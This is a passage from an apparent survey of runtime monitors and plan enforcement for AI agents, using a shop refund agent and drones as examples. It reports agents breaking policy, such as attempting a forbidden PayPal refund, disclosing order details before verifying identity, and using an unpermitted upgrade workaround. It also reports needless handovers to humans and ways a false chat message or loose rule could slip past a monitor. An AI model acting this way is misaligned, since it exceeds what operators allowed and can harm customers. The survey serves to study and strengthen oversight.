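This expression, a Hoare triple, means that if the conditions C_pre are true when p starts, then p finishes and the conditions C_post are true afterwards. For the shop, p could take the amount of the proposed refund, the sum already refunded and the price paid, and return "allow" or "deny". C_pre could require that none of these numbers is negative, and C_post that p returns "allow" only if

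already refunded + proposed refund ≤ price paid

If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, such as a £180 refund that p allows on a £45 kettle, and the model revises its code. The loop runs until the proof succeeds or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The slow part is finished before deployment, so during a run the monitor only has to evaluate p. Miculicich and colleagues use a language model to supply the three numbers p needs, because the agent's data may be unstructured and fixed code would be too inflexible. The proof doesn't cover this step. If a customer falsely writes "I paid £180 for this kettle" and the model takes the price from that message instead of the order record, p returns "allow", which is correct for the price it received. An attacker may therefore be able to get around the check with a false chat message, without finding a bug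 in p.

Language models write both the code and the conditions from the same request, so the proof also can't reveal a misunderstanding of the request that affects both. The questions to the user are meant to catch such misunderstandings. When no user is available, VeriGuard selects the most plausible answers itself, and the proof then shows only that the code matches those guesses.

Miculicich and colleagues tried four responses to a violation: ending the task, blocking the action, halting the tool without returning a result, and telling the agent which policy it broke so it can make a new plan. They evaluated VeriGuard on three benchmarks. Agent Security Bench contains ten agents and 400 attack tools, and measures how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes its original task. The other two, EICU-AC for hospital records and Mind2Web-SC for websites, measure only whether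 the system correctly allows or denies a request, so a good score on them would not show that an agent finishes its work under the policy.

### Code or a second model as the judge

The simplest alternative is to give a language model the policy and ask whether the next action complies. This method requires no formal language, and it can address questions that no formula captures, such as whether an email is misleading. The evidence so far mostly suggests that it works poorly for rules about arithmetic or the order of actions.

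Nguyen's *VerAct* tests a two-layer architecture in which a language model proposes each action and symbolic code decides whether to allow it. The constraints are ones that code handles well, such as medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come first. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded in 80.1% and never violated a constraint. Guardrails made of generated code had a success rate of only 15.4%. This is a reason for caution about VeriGuard's approach, although VeriGuard also tests its generated code and tries to prove it correct.

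When Nguyen had the models verify their own actions, performance dropped by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the drop to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. In the shop, a model might lose track of whether the check came before the refund, or miss that refunds of £20 and £30 exceed the £45 paid. A three-state automaton avoids the first mistake and a running total avoids the second, so a few lines of code handle these questions much better than a second model.

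A separate judge also did badly in the tests by Kamath and colleagues. The judge, DynaGuard-8B, raised conformance but cut the Qwen agent's utility on retail tasks from 25.52% to 9.57%, so the agent would have completed more requests safely without it. In one run with DynaGuard, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details before verifying her identity, which the policy forbids. DynaGuard-8B is a small model, and a current frontier model would probably do better. But capable models also break policies they have been given. When a customer demanded a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it even though the refund policy was in its instructions.

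However, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a model acting as judge reviewed plans for household tasks and reached up to 90% recall and 100% precision, finding up to nine in ten of the faulty steps and flagging no sound ones. They rate that study at high risk of bias. They also cite the more basic concern that a model may justify its own unsafe plan when asked to criticize it.

Symbolic checkers have also done well in robotics. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) reports no hazardous actions on home safety tasks and a 77.3% goal-condition rate, which measures how much of the goal the robot achieves. The planner needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction, so it usually reached an acceptable plan quickly.

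The two kinds of check can also work together. In *VReAct* (2026), each verifier starts with a fixed check in code and can then call a model. Over 47 runs, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections. Nine corrections are far too few to establish a ratio, but the result suggests running the fixed checks first. The shop can start with the free check on order numbers and amounts, and pay for a model call only on matters such as the wording of an email.

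### From ordinary language to formal rules

Every zero-violation result was measured against formal rules. The shop's policy is in English, so a person or a program has to translate it into formal rules, and the monitor will enforce any mistake in the translation.

Suppose the policy states that the agent must not issue a refund unless the order has passed an eligibility check. With c for a positive check and r for a refund, the correct formula is □(r → ◆c). A model might instead write

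□(c → ◇r)

This formula means that a refund must eventually follow every positive check, even though it is well formed and contains the right two events in a plausible order. A monitor using it would allow a refund without a check, and would report a violation when a customer only wanted to know whether the kettle was eligible.

Dantas and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in the field. For translation into temporal logic, they find that leading models write more than 90% of formulas with correct syntax. Getting the meaning right is much harder, and no study in their review achieved an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. They also report results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a problem consists of objects, a starting situation and a goal. Given no examples, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in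 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its problems matched the meaning of the reference. The best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%.

These numbers are weaker evidence about refund rules than they appear. Planetarium tests descriptions of planning problems, which state where objects start and where they should end up. These are quite different from rules about what an agent may do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Dantas and colleagues also cite the result through an earlier survey. They rate the claim "very low", the lowest grade in GRADE, a system from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence, because it rests on a single benchmark in a narrow domain and the supporting study has limitations. A current model writing shop rules could score far higher. The gap between valid syntax and correct meaning is the more durable finding, because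 a program can check syntax by itself but needs a known correct answer to check meaning.

The claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which rests on AgentSpec and Agent-C, gets the same low grade. Only two of the nine graded claims reach "moderate". One is that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that models write temporal logic with correct syntax. Dantas and colleagues start each claim at "high", whereas the usual guidelines start observational studies at "low", so even these grades are generous by that standard.

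The 38 studies in the review are a sample of the field. One person did the original screening. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38, along with ten relevant earlier papers that the first search had missed. Three team members screened the new results and agreed well with one another, so the screening criteria seem clear enough.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in unseen cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped in one place and as precision in another, and reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall usually means the share of risky cases caught, so if the paper uses the term that way, the first description of 95.56% can't be right.

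The individual failures are more informative than these totals. When asked to protect critical configuration files, o1 sometimes wrote a rule that covered only the files in its examples. It turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule for a law that limits speed in fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Each rule would run without an error message, and a person who glanced at its name would probably think it was fine.

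### A correct rule that misses the point

Experts make such mistakes too. In the retail policy that Kamath and colleagues encoded, a refund has to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. They print this condition for the tool that processes returns:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The symbol `||` means "or". The first line compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order. The second accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but nothing in it requires the card to exist or to belong to the customer. Four proposed refunds for a purchase by credit card show the difference:

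| Refund goes to | Policy | Printed condition |
|---|---|---|
| The original credit card | allow | allow |
| The customer's PayPal account | refuse | refuse |
| A gift card in the customer's account | allow | allow |
| A stranger's gift card | refuse | allow |

Agent-C could enforce this condition with a valid proof and 100% conformance and still let a fraudster collect refunds on their own gift card. The payment tool might reject a card from another account, but the protection would then come from the tool rather than the formal rule. A simple fix is to replace the text search with a lookup that returns true only if the card is in this customer's account. The tool's developers would have to provide that lookup.

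Another printed rule has the opposite problem and is too strict. The policy lets the agent identify a customer either by email or by name and postcode, but the rule that guards order details accepts only a lookup by email. It would therefore block access to the order even when the agent had properly identified the customer by name and postcode.

### What people can and cannot repair

Manual validation works best on errors like these. A reviewer can compare each sentence of the policy with its formula and check that every word has a counterpart. The word "existing" has none in the gift-card condition, which strongly suggests that something is missing. The reviewer can also run the monitor on short traces with known answers, including some that should fail. The fourth row of the table would have exposed the problem in seconds, and a trace that checks order 4471 but refunds order 4417 tests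 whether a rule compares order numbers.

The traces come from the same people who wrote or approved the rule, though, so they can't include a case that none of them thought of. A reviewer who has never considered refunds to a stranger's gift card won't write a trace for one. It helps to ask someone with a different job for cases, such as the person who handles the shop's fraud complaints.

Sometimes the policy's wording is ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether an "existing" gift card includes one that the customer added to the account during the same conversation, so no translation can be faithful to the policy on this point. A good reviewer can notice the ambiguity, but only the shop can resolve it, and it should do so before anyone writes the formula.

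Reading the rule also doesn't verify the components it depends on. The Python function behind an AgentSpec predicate needs its own tests, as do the functions that supply Agent-C with facts about orders. VeriGuard's argument extraction is harder to validate because a language model performs it anew for each action. A reviewer can test it on a hundred old conversations, but a new customer may still phrase the price in a way that misleads the model.

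Finally, validation goes out of date. If the shop changes its software so that gift-card identifiers contain "gc" instead of "gift_card", the printed condition will block a refund to a gift card in the customer's account unless that card paid for the order, even though nobody has changed the rule. The shop can rerun its test traces after each change to the policy or the tools, which takes little work once the traces exist. But writing good rules and traces still takes expert time, and Dantas and colleagues doubt that this effort can keep up with the range of jobs people give agents.

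## Holding an agent to an approved plan

A manager who approves the shop's rules still doesn't know what the agent will do about the kettle. A plan specifies this, but a monitor can hold the agent to the plan only if a program can determine whether it allows each tool call.

### What makes a plan checkable

The refund agent's four-line plan (look up the order, check eligibility, refund at most £200, email the customer) isn't precise enough for this. It doesn't cover an order that fails the eligibility check, and it gives no source for the amount. He and colleagues make the planner in their system, Soteria, write in a small programming language that forces it to fill such gaps. In that style, the refund plan might look like this:

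| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up (start) | get the record of order 4417 | Check |
| Check | run the eligibility check on 4417 | Refund if "yes", otherwise Refused |
| Refund | pay back (price paid − already refunded), both from the record | Email |
| Email | write to the address in the record | Done |
| Done | end: task completed | |
| Refused | end: refund not allowed | |

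A program can follow both paths through this table. The amount comes from the order record, so neither path leads to a £180 refund for a £45 kettle. The two end states let a monitor distinguish a finished run from one that stopped partway. The table also shows that a customer whose refund fails the check gets no email, an omission that is hard to spot in the four-line version.

Dantas and colleagues describe work that starts instead from plans in ordinary language. A language model turns each plan into a graph of states, and a model checker tests the graph. GPT-5 achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.3% at classifying whether plans conformed. But nobody verified that the graphs meant the same as the plans, so plans have the same translation problem as written rules.

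### The open agency model

Eric Drexler makes a broader safety argument for separating planning from execution in *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, an essay from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. He contrasts two ways of organizing AI. In the unitary-agent model, one system forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them. In what he calls an open agency, generative models draft many plans in response to a prompt, independent critics help people choose among them, and separate task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Other components monitor the work and guide revisions.

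Under this arrangement, other components execute the plan, so they must be able to read it. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In the shop, one model might draft three ways to settle the kettle complaint, another might criticize them, and the manager might pick one for a component with access to the payment tool to carry out.

Drexler concedes that the model suits some kinds of work better than others. Driving a car needs fast decisions, and a single agent may do it efficiently and without trouble, whereas building a factory already involves separate planners, managers and auditors. A refund conversation falls between the two, since the customer's next message can make the plan obsolete. Drexler also qualifies his claim about readability, saying that plans must make sense to the components that execute them but only "with caveats" to people.

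A more serious objection is that the critics may not be independent of the planner. Drexler's roles describe a division of labour, and he allows that large, capable models could fill all of them. If the same model drafts the plan and criticizes it, it may miss the same fault in both roles, and it could also hide something from the manager in both. Drexler calls for diverse, independent evaluation but doesn't explain how to ensure that the critics are independent.

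Drexler also based his argument on language models that were not agents and whose outputs people mostly discarded. Today an agent that picks its own next action usually executes the plan. Whether it follows the approved plan has to be tested, which requires a way to compare a run with a plan.

### Measuring the distance between a run and a plan

Business analysts have long compared traces with plans in a field called process mining. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading method, alignment, which finds the path through a plan that is closest to the trace. An event that matches a planned step is called a synchronous move, an event with no match in the plan is a log move, and a planned step with no match in the trace is a model move.

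Suppose the refund agent looks up order 4417, queries the courier's tracking page, refunds £45 and emails the customer, without ever checking eligibility. The best alignment is:

| Trace | look up | track parcel | – | refund | email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | look up | – | check | refund | email |

If each mismatch costs 1, this alignment costs 2. Rehse and colleagues define fitness as 1 minus the cost of the best alignment divided by the cost of the worst. The worst alignment matches nothing, so it has four log moves and four model moves and costs 8. The fitness is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) gives a simpler formula, the share of moves that are synchronous, which is 3/5 = 0.6 for the same run.

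These scores treat all mismatches alike. A run whose only deviation is skipping the eligibility check has a fitness of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. A run that makes the check but adds two tracking queries has a fitness of 1 − 2/10, or 0.80, so the agent that paid without checking scores higher than the one that made two harmless extra queries. An analyst can fix this by raising the penalty for a missing check to, say, 20, which lowers the first score to about 0.23. But to choose that number, the analyst must already have decided that the check matters, and a rule expresses this more directly. An alignment that compares only step names also gives a perfect score to a £180 refund, although Rehse and colleagues note that newer techniques take data into account.

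A monitor can also compute an alignment during the run. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) treats this as a shortest-path problem. The method matches the unfinished trace against the beginning of a path, so it does not penalize steps that are not yet due. *I Will Survive* (2022) points out that large process models can demand a lot of computation, but a refund plan with six states should be small enough to avoid this problem.

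Ordinary agent logs must be converted before process-mining software can read them. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a format that records prompts, model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents. The researchers tried it on a simulated coffee shop in which one of four agents decided on refunds. Eighteen practitioners generated 371 traces, some with deliberately induced failures, and regarded the ability to examine an agent's reasoning as an important requirement. The researchers recruited this small group for a range of job roles, so its views are weak evidence of how businesses in general would respond.

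### How often agents follow their plans

An agent's final answer doesn't show whether it followed its plan. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), two runs of a question-answering agent with identical prompts reached the same correct answer through different sequences of actions. Two larger studies examined agents' action sequences.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software bugs, with four language models. The agent's instructions contain a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Nothing enforces it. The researchers assigned each action to a phase and measured compliance as

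PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur at all, and POC is the share that first occur in the right relative order. PPF falls below 1 if the run includes phases outside the plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits without testing scores 0.5 on PPC, 0.5 on POC and 1 on PPF, so its PC is about 0.63. In Liu and colleagues' example of such a run, the patch didn't fix the bug.

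Compliance varied a lot between models. Devstral-small usually followed the plan's order but added extra steps, while the other three often skipped reproducing the bug. When the researchers moved patching ahead of reproduction in the plan, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and repeating it every five steps raised it. Liu and colleagues also report that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Part of that effect comes from DeepSeek-R1, which produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the plan lacked the reproduction phase.

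Following the plan wasn't always best, since each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only when it had no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a test for the bug, but the test was wrong and the agent kept changing the code to pass it. They warn that the models may have seen some of these fixes in training. They advise monitoring compliance as a signal but not maximizing it. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

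SWE-agent's developers wrote that plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, instead had three open-weight models write their own plans and then act step by step with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful only if it carried out every checkable step in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models:

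| Benchmark | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (websites) | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The abstract gives an overall range of 22–45% faithful runs for the first three benchmarks, but in the detailed results one model was faithful in only 12.1% of runs on software bugs. Some decline in faithfulness is inevitable as plans get longer, because one missed step fails the whole run. If an agent followed each step with the same probability, doubling the length of the plan would square the share of faithful runs, so 40% would fall to 16%. On ALFWorld the share fell to about 1% or less, although few plans there were that long.

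It is also unclear what counts as following a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed with a κ of only 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic check agreed with each of them about equally well. Liu and colleagues' annotators, who only had to sort actions into broad phases, reached a κ of 0.99. The difference probably comes more from the plans than from the annotators, because a patch is easy to recognize, while a free-form step such as "search the likely places" has no clear end.

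Oota and colleagues also tried executors that impose the plan's structure. The one closest to holding an agent to an approved plan works through a fixed list without revising it. With this executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 48% to 56% on ALFWorld but fell from 47% to 37% on WebArena. The much larger gain that they highlight, from 48% to 92%, came from an executor that tries several plans and keeps the best result, which a shop can't do with refunds.

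### Soteria, step by step

He et al. built Soteria to enforce rules while keeping the plan useful. Their main example is an airline passenger who wants to cancel reservation RES123. Under the rules, the agent must first confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old.

A language model writes the plan as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are transitions, each with at most one tool call. A guard, which is a true-or-false condition on the data gathered so far, determines when the agent may take a transition. Under the model's plan, the agent looks up the reservation, computes how long ago it was booked, and then cancels it if that was 24 hours ago or less and refuses otherwise.

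Before any tool runs, a verifier follows every path through this graph. For each state s, it keeps a formula Σ(s) describing what is known about the plan's data on arrival there. A transition from s to s′ with guard g contributes

Σ(s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

where δ adds the effect of the action, such as what the tool's contract guarantees about its result. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". It then tries to prove that every call receives valid inputs, that the agent can't get stuck, and that every path obeys every rule.

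The branch on the booking's age passes, because any number is either at most 24 or above 24. The verifier logs the calls along each path, and the rule about flown trips fails because the log for the path to the cancellation contains no check of the flown status. The verifier returns this error to the planner, which can retry up to eight times to repair the plan. If no attempt passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

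When the planner had a library of verified sub-plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without the library. The plan format doesn't allow loops back to an earlier state, which rules out instructions such as "ask again until the photograph is readable".

During the run, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. If the booking is found to be 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. A monitor also checks each proposed call against the rules, whether or not the call is in the plan. If the agent tries to cancel before checking the flown status, the monitor refuses the call and reports the missing check, and the flowchart shows how to continue. AgentSpec and Agent-C can also refuse a call, but they can't then offer the agent a verified route.

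Soteria's strict mode works without this monitor and accepts only fully verified plans. It allows only the transitions in the plan, so an agent that has reached the flown-status check can do only that check.

### What the tests measured

He and colleagues tested the default mode on 207 tasks with four models: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, which involve things like files and documents. Every run with Soteria conformed to the rules, while no baseline exceeded 93% for any model and benchmark. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, with the best baseline first and Soteria second:

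| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. As with Agent-C, the 100% conformance covers only the rules that the monitor enforces, here 98 formulas. A language model drafted these formulas, and the researchers validated them by hand. They corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

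The rules also affect the success rates. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, so an agent that writes a perfect file without reading it back gets no credit. If rule violations are ignored, Soteria reduced the share of Toolathlon tasks completed from 30.2% without any guard to 18.6% for Opus, and from 16.3% to 9.3% for Haiku.

Most of the main results come from a single attempt per task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so Soteria's advantage with this model is uncertain. Soteria had only three planning retries in that test, and the full system would probably score higher.

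Verifying the plan alone helped little. On the airline tasks, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini's at 32%. Adding sub-plans raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. Plans seem to have helped more in retail, where Opus without Soteria often gathered all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it used Soteria.

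### When the world changes after approval

A verified plan can go wrong because time passes. Suppose a passenger's booking is 23 hours old when the agent computes its age. The agent then asks why the passenger wants to cancel, and the passenger replies two hours later. The booking is now too old to cancel, but the trace still records its age as 23 hours.

Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the dialogue, and its verifier starts every plan with an empty log, so a fully verified new plan has to compute the booking's age again. In the default mode, the agent may skip this calculation. The monitor would then allow the cancellation, because the printed rule requires only that some earlier calculation came to 24 hours or less. A rule could instead require a result from the last few minutes. The booking system could also check the age at the moment of cancellation, which would be safer still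 because no time would pass between the check and the action.

Both remedies work because the engineer already knows that bookings go out of date. Suppose instead that the manager approves a plan to send the customer a new kettle of the same model, and overnight the manufacturer recalls that model because it can catch fire. The shop's rules cover refunds and emails but not recalls, so the agent can send a dangerous kettle while following the plan exactly and breaking no rule.

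A capable agent might notice the recall in the stock record and try to offer a refund instead. Holding it to the plan would then make the outcome worse. Soteria's strict mode would block the refund because it isn't in the plan. The agent couldn't easily stop either, because strict mode prompts it to continue if it pauses before the end of the plan.

The obvious fix is to let the agent hand the case to a member of staff from any state. This would have prevented the harm here, but agents may hand over cases too often. Without a guard, Opus transferred the customer to a human in 23 retail tasks that called for a change it could have made.

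### Sensible departures

He and colleagues give an example of a harmless departure. The passenger asks the agent to cancel RES123 and look up another reservation, RES456, and the agent does the lookup just before the cancellation. Like the refund agent's tracking query, this lookup fails in strict mode and passes in the default mode, where the passenger gets both things they asked for.

As a compromise, a monitor could let the agent read freely but require every change to match the plan. This would allow the lookup and stop many harmful improvisations. But if RES456 belongs to someone else, the lookup may disclose a stranger's travel dates, so the monitor would still need rules about whose records the agent may open.

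Departures that change something are harder to judge. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini was asked to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which the airline allows passengers to cancel, and then cancelled both. The passenger got what they wanted, and the benchmark gave full credit. He et al. call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have blocked these cancellations because the agent skipped the flown-status check. But if the agent had made that check and reread the upgraded booking, the printed rules on cancellations and changes would apparently have allowed the workaround. The refund for the recalled kettle is also an unapproved change that breaks no rule, and most people would welcome it.

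Another option is to let the agent revise its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge how well an agent followed its plan and, if it replanned, the new plan as well. In one example, a search agent planned to check every page systematically and then dropped the plan. This approach makes sense for measuring competence, but with an approved plan it would let the agent approve its own departures. Whoever approved the original plan therefore needs to approve the new one.

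### What human approval is worth

In Soteria's tests, people validated the rules, which took a few hours per benchmark, and software verified the plans. It would be hard for people to verify the plans because agents make them so often. If a shop has 400 refund conversations a day with three plans each, a manager who spends one minute on each plan needs 20 hours a day.

Long plans are also hard to review well. A plan with five yes-or-no branches in a row has 32 paths, and few people will trace them all. Reviewers can miss omissions too. Every line in the faulty cancellation plan is reasonable, but the plan leaves out the flown-status rule, and a reviewer who doesn't have that rule in mind would see nothing wrong.

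Approving a plan because it looks sound may also give little assurance that it will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for ALFWorld and found that the grades barely predicted success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. The judge was a small model, and most of its average grades were close to the maximum, so a human expert could well do better. Tools can help the reviewer. Dantas and colleagues cite a user study, with only 12 participants, in which model checking improved the quality of people's plans and their satisfaction.

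Approval is worth even less if nothing enforces the plan. When agents in Oota and colleagues' household tests could see an eight-step plan but weren't forced to follow it, they almost never carried it out as declared.

People are more useful for questions that the rules don't settle. The verifier allows an agent to upgrade a ticket in order to cancel it, but an airline manager would probably object at once. To make such judgements possible, the software could summarize a plan by its effects, for example "pays at most £45 to the original card and sends one email", and have the verifier prove that the summary holds on every path. The manager could review each sub-plan when it enters the library and whenever the policy or the tools change. A person would need to review an individual case only if the agent proposes a change that no approved sub-plan contains, such as refunding a recalled kettle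 instead of replacing it.

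## How monitoring a physical quantity yields a guarantee

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards the edge of its permitted airspace. Its distance from the edge can't jump from 100 m to zero, because the drone has to cover the metres in between. A monitor that measures the distance often enough can therefore act while there is still time to stop, even if nobody understands why the drone's controller chose that course. Runtime assurance engineers have turned this into a mathematical guarantee that holds however bad the controller is.

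### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit to their co-author Lui Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on machines that could do serious damage. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

- the machine itself;
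- an unverified controller, which runs the machine most of the time and may be a neural network, a complex program or a human pilot;
- a fallback controller, which can do little except keep the machine safe;
- a monitor, which measures the machine's state and predicts violations;
- a switch, which determines whose command reaches the motors.

The drone's unverified controller might be a neural network trained to deliver parcels quickly, and its fallback controller might only be able to brake and hover. At each check, the monitor works out whether the fallback could still stop the drone in time if the network kept control until the next check. If so, the network keeps control; otherwise, the switch hands control to the fallback.

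Engineers can analyse a braking manoeuvre thoroughly, but not the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that analysing the manoeuvre doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the analysis when that controller changes.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returned control as soon as the drone was safe again, the network might head straight for the edge, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out moving parts. A *latched* switch avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until another condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem.

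### Permitted states and recoverable states

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the edge, so Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The allowed set C_A contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set C_S contains only those states from which a controller can keep to the rules forever. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in C_A, because it hasn't hit anything, but it is not in C_S.

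For a vehicle at distance d from a boundary, approaching it at speed v and able to brake at a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). The two sets are then

C_A: d ≥ 0
C_S: d ≥ v²/(2a)

If the drone brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 8 m from the edge, it is still in permitted airspace, but no command can keep it there. The shield in the toaster example ruled out the same kind of state when it marked "refunded and awaiting dispatch" as lost. An engineer had to list the shop's states one by one, but one formula covers all of the drone's speeds and distances from the edge.

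The property that makes C_S useful is *forward invariance*:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Here x(t) is the state at time t while the fallback controller is running. Once the state is in the set, it stays there.

Finding such a formula is hard for complicated machines. A monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state during the run, and check that it breaks no rule and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that long simulations are more sensitive to noise, so it helps if the machine can reach a safe state quickly.

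### The drone's tolerance band

A real drone doesn't react instantly or know exactly where it is. Suppose it needs 0.5 s to start braking and its position may be wrong by 1 m. The monitor must act at a distance of

e + v·t + v²/(2a) = 1 + (10 × 0.5) + 10²/(2 × 5) = 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 m

where e is the position error and t the reaction time. The drone's tolerance band is therefore everything more than 16 m from the edge. Nobody had to judge how much deviation seems reasonable, because the number follows from four measurements.

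The same formula shows what each measurement is worth:

| Case | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Original drone | 16 m |
| Reaction takes 2 s | 1 + 20 + 10 = 31 m |
| Speed is 20 m/s | 1 + 10 + 40 = 51 m |
| Brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 1 + 5 + 12.5 = 18.5 m |

If the engineers assume the drone can brake at 5 m/s² but it can only brake at 4 m/s², it can overshoot the edge by up to 2.5 m even if the monitor works perfectly.

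The calculation also assumes that the drone doesn't speed up during its reaction time, but an unverified controller might make it do so. If the network accelerates the drone at 5 m/s² for the full half second, the drone reaches 12.5 m/s and needs 22.25 m. The engineers must either use the larger distance or limit the speed to 10 m/s by some means that the network can't override.

Part of the reaction time is the gap between checks. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, make this gap an explicit term in their proofs for unmanned aircraft. In one example, two drones fly towards each other and the fallback moves one of them sideways. The unverified controller may stay in charge while the gap between the drones exceeds

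D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

D is the separation the drones must keep, V each drone's maximum speed, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. The square root is the time needed to move D metres sideways. With D = 50 m, V = 10 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the gap must exceed 160 m. Checking every 2 s raises the required gap to 190 m. The proof also requires τ to be shorter than the sideways manoeuvre, which takes 5 s here.

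### Keeping a checked escape route

Braking to a hover is easy to verify, but a good fallback for a crowded sky may be as complex as the main controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it in advance. Their system always stores one sequence of commands that it has already checked. For a drone that makes a decision every half second, it works like this:

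1. The network proposes the next command, for example to fly on at 10 m/s.
2. A second unverified controller adds an escape, for example to brake for 2 s and then hover.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole sequence, allowing for every disturbance in its model.
4. If the drone stays within bounds throughout, the checker stores this sequence in place of the old one. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the checker keeps the old one.
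5. The drone carries out the first command in the stored sequence and deletes it.

At 20 m from the edge, flying on for half a second takes the drone 5 m and braking takes another 10 m, so it would stop 5 m short of the edge and the checker accepts the sequence. Half a second later, the drone is 15 m away and the network proposes to fly on again. The drone would now stop exactly at the edge, but its position estimate may be off by 1 m, so the checker rejects the new sequence. The drone continues with the old sequence, in which the next command is to brake, and stops 5 m short of the edge.

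Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a permanently safe sequence and the checker accepts only permanently safe sequences, the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs. The proof is by induction, since the first stored sequence is safe and only another safe sequence can replace it.

A companion theorem covers transparency, in much the same sense as Ligatti and colleagues use the term. The network's own commands always go through if the network always leaves an escape, the second controller always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe sequence.

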